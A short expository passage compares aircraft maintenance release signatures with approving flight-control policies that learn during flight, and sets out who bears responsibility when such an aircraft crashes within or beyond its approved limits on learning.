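After maintenance on an aircraft, an authorized person signs a release before it returns to service. An operator could require the same signature for a policy retrained between flights, with the version number and test results attached. Nobody can sign for each update made in the air, so the signature would have to cover the permission to learn on that flight, including the data the aircraft may use, the limits on change and the conditions for stopping. If the aircraft crashed while learning within those limits, whoever set and approved them would be responsible. The operator would be responsible if it had exceeded them, for example by hanging a heavier load than the approval allowed.
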